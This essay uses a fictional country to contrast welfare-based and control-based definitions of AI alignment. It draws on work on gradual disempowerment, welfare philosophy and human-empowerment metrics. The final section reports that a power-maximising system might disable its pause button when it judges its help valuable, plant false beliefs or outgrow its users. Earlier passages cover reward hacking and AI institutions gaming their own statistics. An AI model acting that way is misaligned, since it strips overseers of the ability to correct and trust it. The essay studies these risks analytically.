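# When Human Welfare Rises and Human Control Falls: A Test Case for Defining AI Misalignment

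## The scenario: better lives, less say over institutions

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. The field has no settled test of success. Some researchers judge a system by how well people live under it, and others ask whether people can still change what it does. The two tests often give the same result, but they differ if AI systems come to run whole institutions well and stop responding to the people they serve.

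In a fictional country, ministries, courts, banks and large companies hand most of their work to AI systems over twenty years. Statisticians there keep two indices, each running from 0 to 1. The outcome index combines welfare indicators (healthy life expectancy, income and reported life satisfaction) and rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The control index tracks people's practical ability, acting together through institutions, to change what an AI-run institution aims at or does. It is the share of publicly backed attempts to change an institution's aims that succeed, and it falls from 0.60 to 0.05.

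In a typical attempt, voters might use a referendum to tell the health service to put home care ahead of hospital care. In the first year, the referendum passes and the service rewrites its plans. In the twentieth year, a similar referendum passes by a similar margin, but the service carries on much as before, and patients keep getting healthier. The scenario assumes that people ask for changes of about the same size at both dates, since otherwise the index might fall only because voters had become more ambitious.

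Under a welfare-based definition, a system is aligned to the degree that it makes people's lives go well, so the country's institutions are better aligned than they were twenty years earlier. A control-based definition treats a system as aligned only if people can still redirect it, meaning they can change its aims or conduct against its current course and have the change take effect. By this definition, the institutions have become misaligned.

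In most cases, the two definitions lead to the same judgment. If both indices had risen, supporters of either definition could have called the country a success, and if both had collapsed, a failure. Here, supporters of the welfare-based definition must, awkwardly, hold that alignment improved while 55 of every 60 successful attempts at change disappeared. Supporters of the control-based definition must hold, just as awkwardly, that institutions can go badly wrong while nearly everyone living under them does better. The definitions conflict less in the reverse case, where a country keeps its control index at 0.60 while its people get sicker and poorer. The control-based definition sets only a necessary condition for alignment, so its supporters can agree that this country's institutions are misaligned for some other reason.

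### Alignment of one system and of a whole society

A single AI system is aligned if it behaves as the people who built it wanted. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system to shorten waiting lists, and the system does so by making appointments so hard to book that patients give up. The system has met its stated target but is misaligned, because the hospital wanted people treated.

An economy or a state has no designer whose intentions could serve as the standard. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave the scenario its usual name, uses the supply of coffee as an example. Nobody planned the whole chain of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, and most of them act out of self-interest. Coffee still turns up reliably where people want it because consumers have money to spend, mainly from paid work. Kulveit and colleagues apply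 the word "aligned" to such systems too, to the extent that they satisfy what humans want. They consider present-day economies, states and cultures fairly aligned in that sense, but add that nothing guarantees this alignment.

In the fictional country, the tax system may assess every return correctly and the planning system may issue permits in an hour, each passing all its operator's tests, while citizens gradually lose the ability to steer the government as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even when every individual AI system follows its local instructions. If they are right, aligning systems one at a time would not prevent the outcome in the worked case.

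### How control could go without a takeover

People now influence large institutions in two ways. Explicit influence is deliberate, as when people vote, choose between products, boycott companies, strike, give to causes, or decide which industries to work in. Implicit influence exists because institutions cannot run without human work. A government that impoverishes its taxpayers loses revenue. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its security services. Culture has had a similar limit, since ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

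Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more and attracts less notice, because no one has ever lived in a society without it. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and needs less from its citizens. Such states tend to be more independent of the people they govern. The comparison is limited, since rentier states still depend on human soldiers and officials.

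According to the paper, consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have taken around 60% of it for over a century. People's wants therefore drive most of the demand in the economy, and their work provides most of the supply. The spending share was still close to 70% in September 2025, at 68.18% in the official series reproduced in YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), above its long-run average of 64.38%.

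The labour figure looks less solid. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The series covers only nonfarm businesses, which account for about 76% of GDP, so it does not exactly match the 60%. Using data that were later revised, Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reported that the share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, with most readings since 2010 between 54% and 57%. Most of the decline therefore came well before AI could do much office work, so it is weak evidence that AI is displacing people. It does show that labour's share can change substantially in a rich country without anyone deciding that it should.

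In this scenario, firms come under pressure to delegate decisions to AI. A firm that lets an AI system choose suppliers and investments may act faster and more cheaply than a rival that insists on human sign-off, and in a competitive market the rival loses business. AI systems are also easier to scale, because copying a trained system takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions for human workers, but few equivalents for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a line of work, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers even less reason to delay automating it. States face similar pressure from each other, above all in military planning.

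*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that purely human work will probably lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants before it loses out to autonomous machines. If the people in those teams mostly pass along what the assistant produces, and that output expresses values they would not have expressed on their own, economically important work could reflect human values less and less while humans still appear to be doing it.

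As delegation spreads, both kinds of influence weaken. Implicit influence goes first, because an institution that no longer needs human work is not harmed when people withhold it. A strike costs an employer little if machines can replace the workers. Explicit influence can last much longer, at least formally. In the fictional country, elections still take place, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, and other AI systems carry the laws out. An oversight board needs another AI system to explain any decision it wants to check. Consumers still choose what to buy, though their spending may be a shrinking part of an economy in which AI systems increasingly trade with one another.

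Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would reliably notice the problem and use whichever institution still answers to them to rein in the others. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but the state no longer depends on its citizens for revenue, and they now depend on it for income. Likewise, a government with powers to protect people from manipulative AI-made media gains a great deal of influence over what they see and think. Both remedies rely on one institution, which has its own reasons to delegate.

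Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that each decision to delegate could be reasonable while the decisions together weaken the institutions through which people challenge or revise anything. In the fictional country, for example, the health service delegated planning because the AI system made better plans, and the outcome index rose partly for that reason. By the time voters wanted different plans, few officials could have written them.

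*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a weak point in the mechanism, which is that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some tasks still needed people, those people would keep some leverage, and the control index might level off far above 0.05. The objection affects how likely the worked case is, but it matters less for using the case to compare definitions, which requires only that the case could happen.

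### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but lose their share of influence. Their income might come from owning capital, redistribution or a universal basic income. Government might look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, while citizens can no longer take a meaningful part in it. In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much influence that they struggle to meet basic needs, even in a rich economy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or supply chains that serve humans might decline because serving machines is more profitable.

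The fictional country, with its outcome index at 0.80, is a case of relative disempowerment. Whether a country could stay prosperous in that condition or would slide into absolute disempowerment is a separate question.

Relative disempowerment is easy to miss because people can check their own income but not their share of influence. Economic models show how the two can move in opposite directions. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises output by about 1.38% and the wage by about 0.35%. Workers see a gain on their payslips, but labour's share of income falls by about 1.0% because pay grows more slowly than output. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace human work. When it is between 1 and about 3.03, more AI raises the wage but lowers labour's share. Above 3.03, the wage itself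 falls, and workers can see the loss.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow the process to its long-run limit. In their model, machines take over tasks at the rate λg, while the economy can build up capital at the rate (A − ρ − δ)/η. Here A is what a unit of capital produces once machines can do everything, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, ρ is people's impatience and η is the strength of their preference for steady consumption over time. If λg is larger than that rate, the wage settles at the constant A while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income goes to zero. If automation is somewhat slower, wages grow indefinitely and labour's share approaches one. Whether workers lose economic weight therefore depends on whether automation outpaces investment, which the model does not determine.

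In the simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from this work, wages rise at first and collapse only as full automation approaches. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) concludes that the United States is still in the rising phase. Its estimates imply that further automation would raise average wages even as labour's share fell further. The paper also warns that inequality would grow, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital. Someone who judged the transition by average pay would therefore see no cause for alarm in the years when changing course was easiest.

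American figures for the third quarter of 2026 show a faint version of the pattern. The economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), while labour's share of income fell to its lowest level in records going back to 1947. Workers were still slightly better off, as hourly pay had risen 1.0% after inflation over the preceding year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But labour's share is only a rough proxy for influence, because voters can keep full control of a government while capital takes a growing part of income. The figures also show nothing like the fictional country's fall from 60 successful attempts to 5.

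### Neighbouring cases

People usually keep the means to take back tasks they delegate. A city that hires an AI system to run its buses, and can dismiss it next spring, has lost very little control. For Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it, so dependence or a temporary gap in control is not enough. They represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, much like the control index, and keep it separate from the probability that a loss will prove permanent. In the worked case, a control index of 0.05 describes the country in year twenty but does not prove that the condition will last. To rule out delegation that can be reversed, the case must also specify that attempts to take the work back from the AI systems are among the 95 in 100 that fail. Parliament may still have every constitutional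 power to take the work back, without any practical ability to use it.

The worked case also differs from a sudden takeover, the scenario that has shaped most research on catastrophic AI risk. In a takeover, an AI system with its own goals makes an abrupt move for power, perhaps after deceiving its developers for a time. No system does this in the fictional country, and historians could not name the day human control ended. The public also never voted for a handover, a deliberate grant to AI systems of lasting authority over society's direction. Takeover scenarios are poor tests of the two definitions because people in them usually end up both worse off and powerless, so both definitions lead to the same verdict.

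Rule by a few humans is harder to distinguish from the worked case because the control index would be the same. If a dozen executives or generals used obedient AI systems to run the country, publicly backed attempts at change would fail just as often. But those few people could still redirect the institutions, and the public could at least try the familiar remedies against oligarchy. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economic debate has concentrated on this danger, and they ask for equal attention to the possibility that humans lose power altogether, with politicians as unable as citizens to influence decisions. The worked case is an example of this second possibility, because ministers, owners and chief executives do no better than voters when they try to change an institution's aims.

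CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea to mainstream news in October 2026, and the coverage also raised the related problem of individuals letting chatbots think for them. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) followed a day later and moved from the institutional argument to students who hand their reasoning over to AI tools. The two problems may reinforce each other, since people who have stopped making decisions are unlikely to organise a referendum, but either could occur alone. The citizens of the fictional country may be well informed, argue fiercely and vote in large numbers, and still see 95 of every 100 attempts fail.

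## Definitions that judge AI by how well people live

Under a welfare-based definition, the fictional country's institutions are a success because health, income and life satisfaction all improved. But that conclusion depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have at least three accounts of this. Each account produces a different welfare-based definition, and these definitions don't all lead to the same conclusion about the country.

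In AI research, welfare is one possible goal among several. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things a system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as shown by behaviour, preferences they would have with full information, interests, and values. A system aligned with interests does what is objectively best for the person. Gabriel saw considerable merit in this option, partly because such a system would not help people harm themselves, and partly because people disagree less about basic human needs than about which ends are rational. Gabriel still considered it incomplete, because punishing an innocent scapegoat might serve a society's collective interest by averting violence and would still be wrong. The discussion also mostly concerns one person and one AI system, while a health service has millions of users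 whose interests conflict. The worked case avoids that difficulty by assuming that nearly everyone gains.

### Pleasure, desires and lists

Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three types in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as now standard, though it argues for a different classification. On hedonistic theories, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Control has no value of its own, so losing it matters only if the loss hurts, for example through frustration or anxiety. Since people in the fictional country report more satisfaction than before, any such hurt was presumably smaller than the gains, and a hedonist would call the institutions aligned. John Stuart Mill's hedonism makes this verdict less certain because it ranks pleasures by quality as well as by intensity and duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's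 *Well-Being* explains that, on Mill's view, no amount of animal pleasure could equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. If governing oneself is a higher pleasure, a comfortable population might have lost more than it gained.

On desire theories, people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes two philosophers who considered this the dominant view among economists. The view suits economists because they can observe people's choices but cannot easily compare different people's pleasures.

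Desire theories imply no single verdict on the country, because its citizens want different things from a referendum. A voter who backed home care only because she expected it to improve her health has lost little if hospital care made her healthier. Someone who would rather die at home has lost something, even if he has never thought about democracy. For a citizen who wants the public to be in charge, every ignored referendum counts against the institutions, even if she voted against the winning side. Experiments are needed to find out how many people feel that way and how strongly.

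The verdict also depends on how the theory combines desires. If it simply adds up all the satisfied desires in a life, thousands of small desires for quick permits and short queues will probably outweigh a few political ones. Parfit objected that simple addition would count someone as better off for being addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, which a free supply then satisfies. The same method would overrate an institution that created desires and then satisfied them.

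Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, which more naturally include a wish for self-government. But such desires can rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan, raised in a monastery, who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or gardener. People born late in the country's twenty years would know about as little about a government that answers to voters. Under informed-desire theories, their welfare depends on what they would want if they knew the facts about both kinds of government, which no ordinary survey can measure.

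Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Gabriel's examples of widely accepted goods include health, security, education, social relationships and autonomy. The country's institutions are aligned if autonomy is not on the list, but if it is, they may have done worse on autonomy while doing better on several other goods.

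Even if the list includes autonomy, it may miss the loss of control, depending on what autonomy means. A person can make informed, reflective choices about her work, partner and town in a country where no referendum has any effect. Adding "participation in public life" would not help, since citizens still vote and argue. To register a control index of 0.05, the list needs an item for collective decisions that take effect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the further problem of who decides what goes on the list, and whether they may disregard people whose preferences do not match it. In year twenty, an AI-run ministry might well decide what goes on the list.

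A definition built around welfare can also require human control. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Following earlier research, they divide flourishing into five domains: physical and mental health, contentment with one's life, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. A failed referendum would not show up in any of these. But their definition also requires that systems support flourishing in a "user-authored" way, with individuals and communities deciding what the system should pursue. They warn that without this kind of pluralism, the programme could become paternalistic, overruling people's choices for their own good. The fictional country could score highly in all five domains and still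 fail their definition.

All three theories concern only what is good for a person. To define alignment using one of them, its supporters must add that only welfare determines whether a system is aligned. That claim resembles welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value, and people can reject it whatever they think welfare is. A hedonist could agree that life in the country has improved and still think its health service was wrong to ignore the vote.

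### How much weight control would need

If control does form part of welfare, its weight decides the case. Let w be the share of overall welfare W that depends on control, with the rest depending on the outcome index:

W = (1 − w) × outcomes + w × control

In year one, both indices stand at 0.60, so W is 0.60 whatever the weight. In year twenty:

W = (1 − w) × 0.80 + w × 0.05 = 0.80 − 0.75w

W has risen only if 0.80 − 0.75w is greater than 0.60, which means that w, the weight on control, must be below 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. W rises to 0.725 if the weight is 10%, and falls to 0.425 if it is 50%. If the statisticians added control as a fourth indicator, equal in weight to health, income and satisfaction, w would be 25% and W would rise slightly, from 0.60 to 0.6125.

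The figure of 27% depends on how the statisticians built their scales. If they had scaled outcomes so that the same improvements ran from 0.60 to 0.70, the threshold would fall to about 15%. The figure also depends on adding the two parts, which lets a large enough gain in income offset any loss of control. If they multiplied the parts instead, using a weighted geometric mean, very low scores would count for more and the threshold would be about 10%. So 27% does not measure how much control is really worth. The calculation does show that anyone who says "welfare rose" in this country has assumed some weight for control, even if that weight is zero.

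*The Standard of Living*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1985), analyses this kind of comparison in general terms. A situation that is better than another in some valued respect and worse in none is better overall, without any need for weights. If it is better in one respect and worse in another, the two can't be ranked until someone supplies weights. This problem arises even within the outcome index. From 1780 to 1820, the British death rate fell steadily while measures of working-class wealth barely rose. From 1820 to 1840, wealth rose a little, but the death rate stopped falling and then rose.

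Sen thought exact weights were unnecessary because agreeing on a range can be enough. On the original scales, people who all give control between 5% and 20% of the weight can agree that the country improved, and people who all give it between 30% and 60% can agree that it got worse. A group whose weights run from 10% to 40% would disagree about whether the country improved.

Common indicators give control little or no weight. National income measures what an economy produces, and the five domains of flourishing in *Positive Alignment* do not include control. Surveys of life satisfaction may capture a little of it, since people who resent their powerlessness may give lower scores, but they do not measure it separately. Choosing these weights is a value judgment, although it looks like a technical choice. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, objected to "burying" such judgments in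 a mechanical convention like market prices, and wanted open public discussion to settle the weights. Citizens of the fictional country could debate the matter and agree on 40%, but getting an AI-run statistics office to adopt that figure would, like their other attempts at change, have about one chance in twenty of success.

### Alignment as getting what people want

The paper behind the scenario uses a desire-based definition of this kind. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want", individually or collectively. They say they are not judging whether such systems are ethical or just. Yet they call prosperous disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential", even if quality of life never drops below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources toward ends it chose. Their definition makes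 it hard to explain what people would have lost if they had everything they wanted.

One answer is that people want control itself, so losing it leaves an important want unsatisfied. This makes the paper consistent, but only for populations that want control. Another answer, which fits the passage better, is that many wants go unmet compared with what was possible. The economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe grows enormously while nearly all its activity goes into machine operations, and people could have used some of that wealth for their own purposes. But the fictional country's institutions could be generous enough to leave no such shortfall.

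The loss might also come in the future, if institutions that satisfy people's wants today drift away from what people want later and nobody can correct them. That is a prediction about whether welfare will last, and it gives no reason to call the country misaligned while welfare is still rising. Finally, Kulveit and colleagues could treat alignment and human potential as separate standards, which their disclaimer about ethics would allow. They would then have to accept that a society whose people are prosperous, contented and powerless is aligned, although they discuss relative disempowerment under the heading "Misaligned Economy".

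These answers deal with the tension for most realistic populations, because most people probably want some say or could use more resources. They fail for a population that lacks nothing and does not care who decides. To call that population's situation a loss, Kulveit and colleagues need a value other than satisfied wants. They come close to using one when they discuss culture. They grant that culture largely determines what people prefer but say one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare, which implies a standard of welfare beyond those preferences. They are also less severe in that discussion, describing a human culture that thrives at the margins of a machine-made one as "not obviously bad in and of itself".

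### The experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) gives the best-known argument against judging a life by how it feels. Nozick imagined a device that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses the experiences in advance and, once inside, does not know where she is. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and because we want to be a certain sort of person. A survey article also titled *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) reduces the argument to two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism implies that it would be. From these it follows that hedonism is false.

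Hedonists have replied that people refuse to enter the experience machine for irrelevant reasons. They may fear that the machine will break, or they may prefer what they are used to. When asked to imagine that they are already in such a machine, many people say they would not want to leave. Bramble thinks this reply doesn't address the premise, which is about what is best for someone, not what anyone would choose. One can imagine a stranger in a machine that never fails and still judge that the stranger is missing something. Roger Crisp, a philosopher sympathetic to hedonism, questions that judgment. He suggests that evolution may have given us a taste for authenticity because this taste protected early humans from deception, whether or not authenticity is good for us. Bramble asks in return which intuitions about welfare would survive the same objection.

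Unlike users of an experience machine, patients in the fictional country really are healthier, so the objection mainly weakens the part of the outcome index that records how people feel about their lives. Nozick's less famous "result machine" is a closer parallel. It produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. Nozick was disturbed that all these devices live our lives for us. The country's institutions give people less than the result machine would, because the good results they deliver are often different from the ones voters asked for.

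A supporter of the welfare-based definition can answer that citizens still run their private lives, and that even in year one no single voter among millions brought about much. This seems a fair reply to the charge that a machine is living people's lives for them, but it does not settle whether people have lost something they had only as a group.

Nozick meant his argument to apply to desire theories too, although they seem to escape it because a person in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one. In a later passage, he says that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". Someone who takes the same view of control would say that the country has lost something even if its citizens stop caring. The preference for the familiar also makes opinion polls there hard to interpret, because habit might lead people to refuse to give up control in year one and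 to decline to take it back in year twenty.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Adaptive preferences are wants that have shrunk to fit what a person can get. Sen used them to argue against theories that equate welfare with pleasure or with satisfied desires. He denied that someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill is doing well just because religion or propaganda has made her content. Her desires are no better as evidence of her welfare, because people who expect disappointment lose the courage to want things. Gabriel applies the point to AI, arguing that a system that acts on the preferences of people reconciled to deprivation would be acting on data shaped by entrenched discrimination.

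In the fictional country, referendums might fail for ten years until people stopped hoping for anything from them. Reported satisfaction would then rise partly because people were no longer disappointed. The worked case excludes the most extreme form of this, since citizens in year twenty still ask for changes as large as before, but they may care less when their requests fail.

The objection is weaker here than in Sen's examples, which concern people whose lives were plainly bad. These citizens are healthy and prosperous and have good reason to be content. If they have adapted, it is only to the loss of control. Their earlier attachment to control also had causes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. Anyone who discounts the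 citizens' indifference in year twenty because circumstances produced it needs a reason not to discount their enthusiasm for control in year one.

Sen's remedy is to ask people what they value, which can differ from what they want and from how they feel. Sen notes that people can, without contradiction, still value something after learning to be happy without it. A survey could ask the citizens whether they still value control. Sen adds that the question of paternalism arises when someone rejects a person's own evaluation of her life, not when someone merely distrusts her mood or desires. If the citizens thought it over freely, with good information, and still placed no value on control, critics could no longer overrule them by pointing to adaptation alone.

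### Statistics from the institutions themselves

If AI systems run the ministries and the statistics office, they also produce much of the evidence that they are doing well. They could misreport it or, more subtly, pursue the indicator instead of what it stands for. Gabriel mentions an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles without finishing the race. A health service whose target is life satisfaction could raise the figure by treating depression or by convincing people that things were fine, and the survey answers would look the same.

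Welfare statistics have served governments in this way from the start. William Petty began the measurement of living standards with his *Political Arithmetick* of about 1676, which he presented to the King. He meant to show that the King's subjects were "not in so bad a condition as discontented Men would make them", and he may have been right.

Some indicators are easier to distort than others. Deaths are hard to hide from the families of the dead. Income figures are easier to distort because they rest on estimates of prices and quality that few outsiders could redo. Life satisfaction is the easiest to distort, because an institution that supplies people's news and companionship can change how they answer surveys without altering any data.

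Independent statisticians could answer much of this objection. They would need access to the records and freedom to publish, but no power to change what any institution does, so a supporter of the welfare-based definition could demand strict auditing and still give control no weight. But if an institution withdrew the statisticians' access, someone would have to be able to make it restore that access. Even under a definition based purely on welfare, people must therefore keep a little control to know how well they live.

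### Sen on well-being and agency

Sen doubted that welfare, however broadly defined, covers everything that matters in a person's life. In his 1984 lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, he viewed people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and held that neither can be reduced to the other. He defined agency achievement by whatever aims a person has, including aims that don't benefit her. Someone who gives her life for a cause and wins has achieved a great deal as an agent but greatly harmed her well-being.

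Many supporters of the home-care referendum might be young and healthy and never need the care themselves. Their vote would then be an example of what Sen calls "commitment", an action that does not benefit the agent on balance. When the health service ignores these voters, their own health and income need not suffer, but they have failed at something they set out to do. An outcome index of 0.80 does not record that failure. But if their real aim was healthier patients, they got that result and perhaps have less to complain about.

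Sen also separated the opportunities people have from the process by which things happen to them. In one example, Natasha decides to go out for the evening, and authoritarian guardians then order her to go out. She does what she had already chosen to do, but the guardians have still violated her freedom. The health service would treat its voters similarly if it chose home care for its own reasons and would have ignored them had they voted otherwise. By the definition in Kulveit and colleagues' footnote, that service could count as perfectly aligned with voters who wanted home care and nothing more.

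Another of Sen's examples could apply to a planning system. Women tend to live longer than men when both receive equal care, so a service that aimed only to equalise lifespans could justify giving women less medical attention. Sen thinks fair process should be able to override that aim, even if pursuing it would make outcomes more equal.

Supporters of a list theory could try to accommodate Sen by adding agency and fair process to their list of goods. The weight on control would then no longer be near zero, and their verdict on the country might match that of a control-based definition. But the voter who campaigns on behalf of strangers is not pursuing her own good, so a list of what is good for her misdescribes what she is doing. Sen also wrote, about the different parts of the standard of living, that "when we hear of variety, we need not invariably reach for our aggregator". If the country's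 statisticians extended that advice to control, they would publish 0.80 and 0.05 side by side and leave W uncalculated. Readers would get an accurate picture of the country but would not learn whether its institutions are aligned.

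## Definitions that judge AI by whether people can change its course

Under a control-based definition, the fictional country's institutions are misaligned because people can no longer redirect them, however well patients are doing. The two published numbers alone don't determine whether the institutions are misaligned. Supporters of this definition don't have to say what makes a life go well, but they must explain what counts as being able to change an institution and who needs that ability.

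### Powers that nobody uses

Whether people control something depends on what would happen if they tried to change it, even if they never try. Health and income, by contrast, can be measured from what actually happens. A second country might go ten years without anyone proposing a change to its health service, perhaps because people like its current plans. If they voted for a change in a referendum, the service might rewrite its plans the next morning, or it might ignore the vote. Because no vote has been held, a visitor would see the same hospitals and contented patients in either case.

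The control index avoids this problem only because people in the worked case keep trying. It is the share of attempts that succeed, so a country with no attempts would have no index. Attempts can also mislead. A successful referendum shows little about control if the service was about to switch to home care anyway, which is why redirecting an institution means changing its conduct against its current course. Referendums can also fail because voters asked for something impossible. And people tend to attempt changes they expect to achieve, so citizens who had learned to ask only for small things could produce an index of 0.90. Deliberate trials, in which officials order a change partly to see whether it happens, would be better evidence.

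Formal control is the legal right to decide, and effective control is the ability to make a decision take effect. By Sienicki and Sienicki's fairly modest standard, people have effective control of an AI system if they can, through suitable institutions, shape its important aims, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements it works under. They need not supervise every action or understand every component. For example, a board that can dismiss the health service's AI supplier and hire another has effective control even if none of its members can read code.

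Control can also be individual or collective, and the control index measures only collective control. A citizen who chooses her own doctor and can refuse treatment has a good deal of individual control over her health care, but she may have no say in what the health service is for. Conversely, a public whose referendums always take effect could vote to abolish the choice of doctor.

Finally, people can lose control for a while or for good. Sienicki and Sienicki do not calibrate their 0-to-1 value for human agency, and they leave open how influence is divided among people and which decisions must stay open to challenge. A value of 0.05 on their scale therefore can't be equated with a control index of 0.05. For permanence they use a separate quantity:

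Q = P(people keep or regain meaningful agency | the hazardous process occurs)

Agency and Q can diverge. A government that hands its ministries to AI systems for a year during an epidemic, with a recall clause that works, has low agency that year but a high Q. A public that still wins most of its referendums could have a low Q if the last officials able to write a health plan were about to retire and nobody was training replacements. For disempowerment to count as permanent, the paper also requires that people have no realistic way back, which needs separate evidence. The paper notes that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never will. The same is true of a public that has lost control.

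The control-based definition does not require the loss of control to be permanent. Under this definition, the country's institutions are misaligned in year twenty because only five in a hundred attempts to change their course succeed, even if a later generation regains control of them.

### Control measured in bits

Some computer scientists have tried to measure people's power without waiting for them to use it. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a quantity they called "empowerment". As Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, explain, it is the information capacity of the channel between a person's actions and the states of the world that follow:

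E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, and I is the mutual information between them, which is how many bits of information about the state an observer would gain by learning the action. The maximum is over every possible pattern of choosing among the actions. Empowerment therefore measures what people could bring about, whatever they usually do, so it includes power they don't use.

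Suppose the whole electorate is one person with two possible actions, voting for home care or leaving hospital care in place. If the service always follows the vote, anyone who knows the vote knows the outcome, and E is one bit. E is zero if the service provides hospital care regardless, because the vote then carries no information about the outcome. In the worked case, if leaving the plans alone always preserves them and a vote for change succeeds at the rate given by the control index, E is about 0.41 bits in year one and 0.03 bits in year twenty.

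A service that reliably did the opposite of every vote would also score one full bit on this measure, because the vote would still determine the outcome. Voters who understood this could get home care by voting against it, but those who did not would be worse off than if the service had ignored them. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object more generally that a purely information-theoretic measure has no clear interpretation in terms of people's ability to reach their goals.

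Their own metric starts from goals. A goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want. For each goal, an AI system estimates the probability V that the person would reach it if she wanted it, allowing for what she knows, the mistakes she tends to make and how other people behave. In the 2025 version, her power is

W = log₂ Σ V^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ, which they set at 2 in their experiment, rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1), or one bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes that she could each reach half the time, has log₂(4 × ¼), or zero. The system never has to guess what anyone actually wants, so a power that nobody uses still counts.

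The 2026 paper derives much of the formula from axioms. One requires that adding a goal the person cannot reach leave her score unchanged. Another requires that her power over two unrelated parts of life equal the sum of her power over each. From these and five further conditions, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power must take this logarithmic form.

Heitzig and Potham then combine people's scores in a way that strongly favours equality. In one version of their formula, the total is −log₂ Σ 2^(−W), summed over people. Two people with one bit each have a total of zero. If one person has ten bits (a choice among 1,024 certain outcomes) and the other has none, the total is slightly below zero, so the equal arrangement ranks higher. They chose the parameter that controls this preference for equality so that no gain to a person who already has a choice between two options could offset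 taking away someone else's last such choice. A country run by a dozen executives with obedient AI systems would score badly on this measure.

The researchers tested the idea by training a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. They did not tell the robot which square that was, and rewarded it only for increasing her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. The experiment shows that a robot trained on this metric can help a person without guessing what she wants, at least when she is the only person in a tiny world.

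The metric fits the worked case less well, because it scores what each person can bring about given what everyone else does, and so it largely misses collective control. Suppose a referendum has two possible outcomes and a million other voters, each equally likely to vote either way. A single voter raises the chance of her preferred outcome from 50% to about 50.04%. With ζ at 2, her score is just above minus one bit, the lowest possible with two outcomes. Now suppose the service ignores the vote and always provides hospital care. One outcome is now certain, so her score rises to zero. By this measure, she has more power under a predictable institution that nobody can influence than in a close, binding election. Treating the electorate as one agent reverses the ranking, since its power falls from one bit to zero when the service ignores the vote.

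Better health and higher incomes would also raise most people's scores, because healthier, richer people can reach more of their goals. The fictional country could easily score higher in year twenty than in year one.

An AI system can also increase people's power over the world while reducing their power over the system itself. Heitzig and Potham found that a system pursuing their objective would usually leave its pause button working but might disable it if it estimated that its help was valuable enough. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them reach their goals. It might also become more powerful than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it could use. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when total human power increases. Under a control-based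 definition, disabling the pause button counts against the system even if its estimate of its own usefulness is correct.

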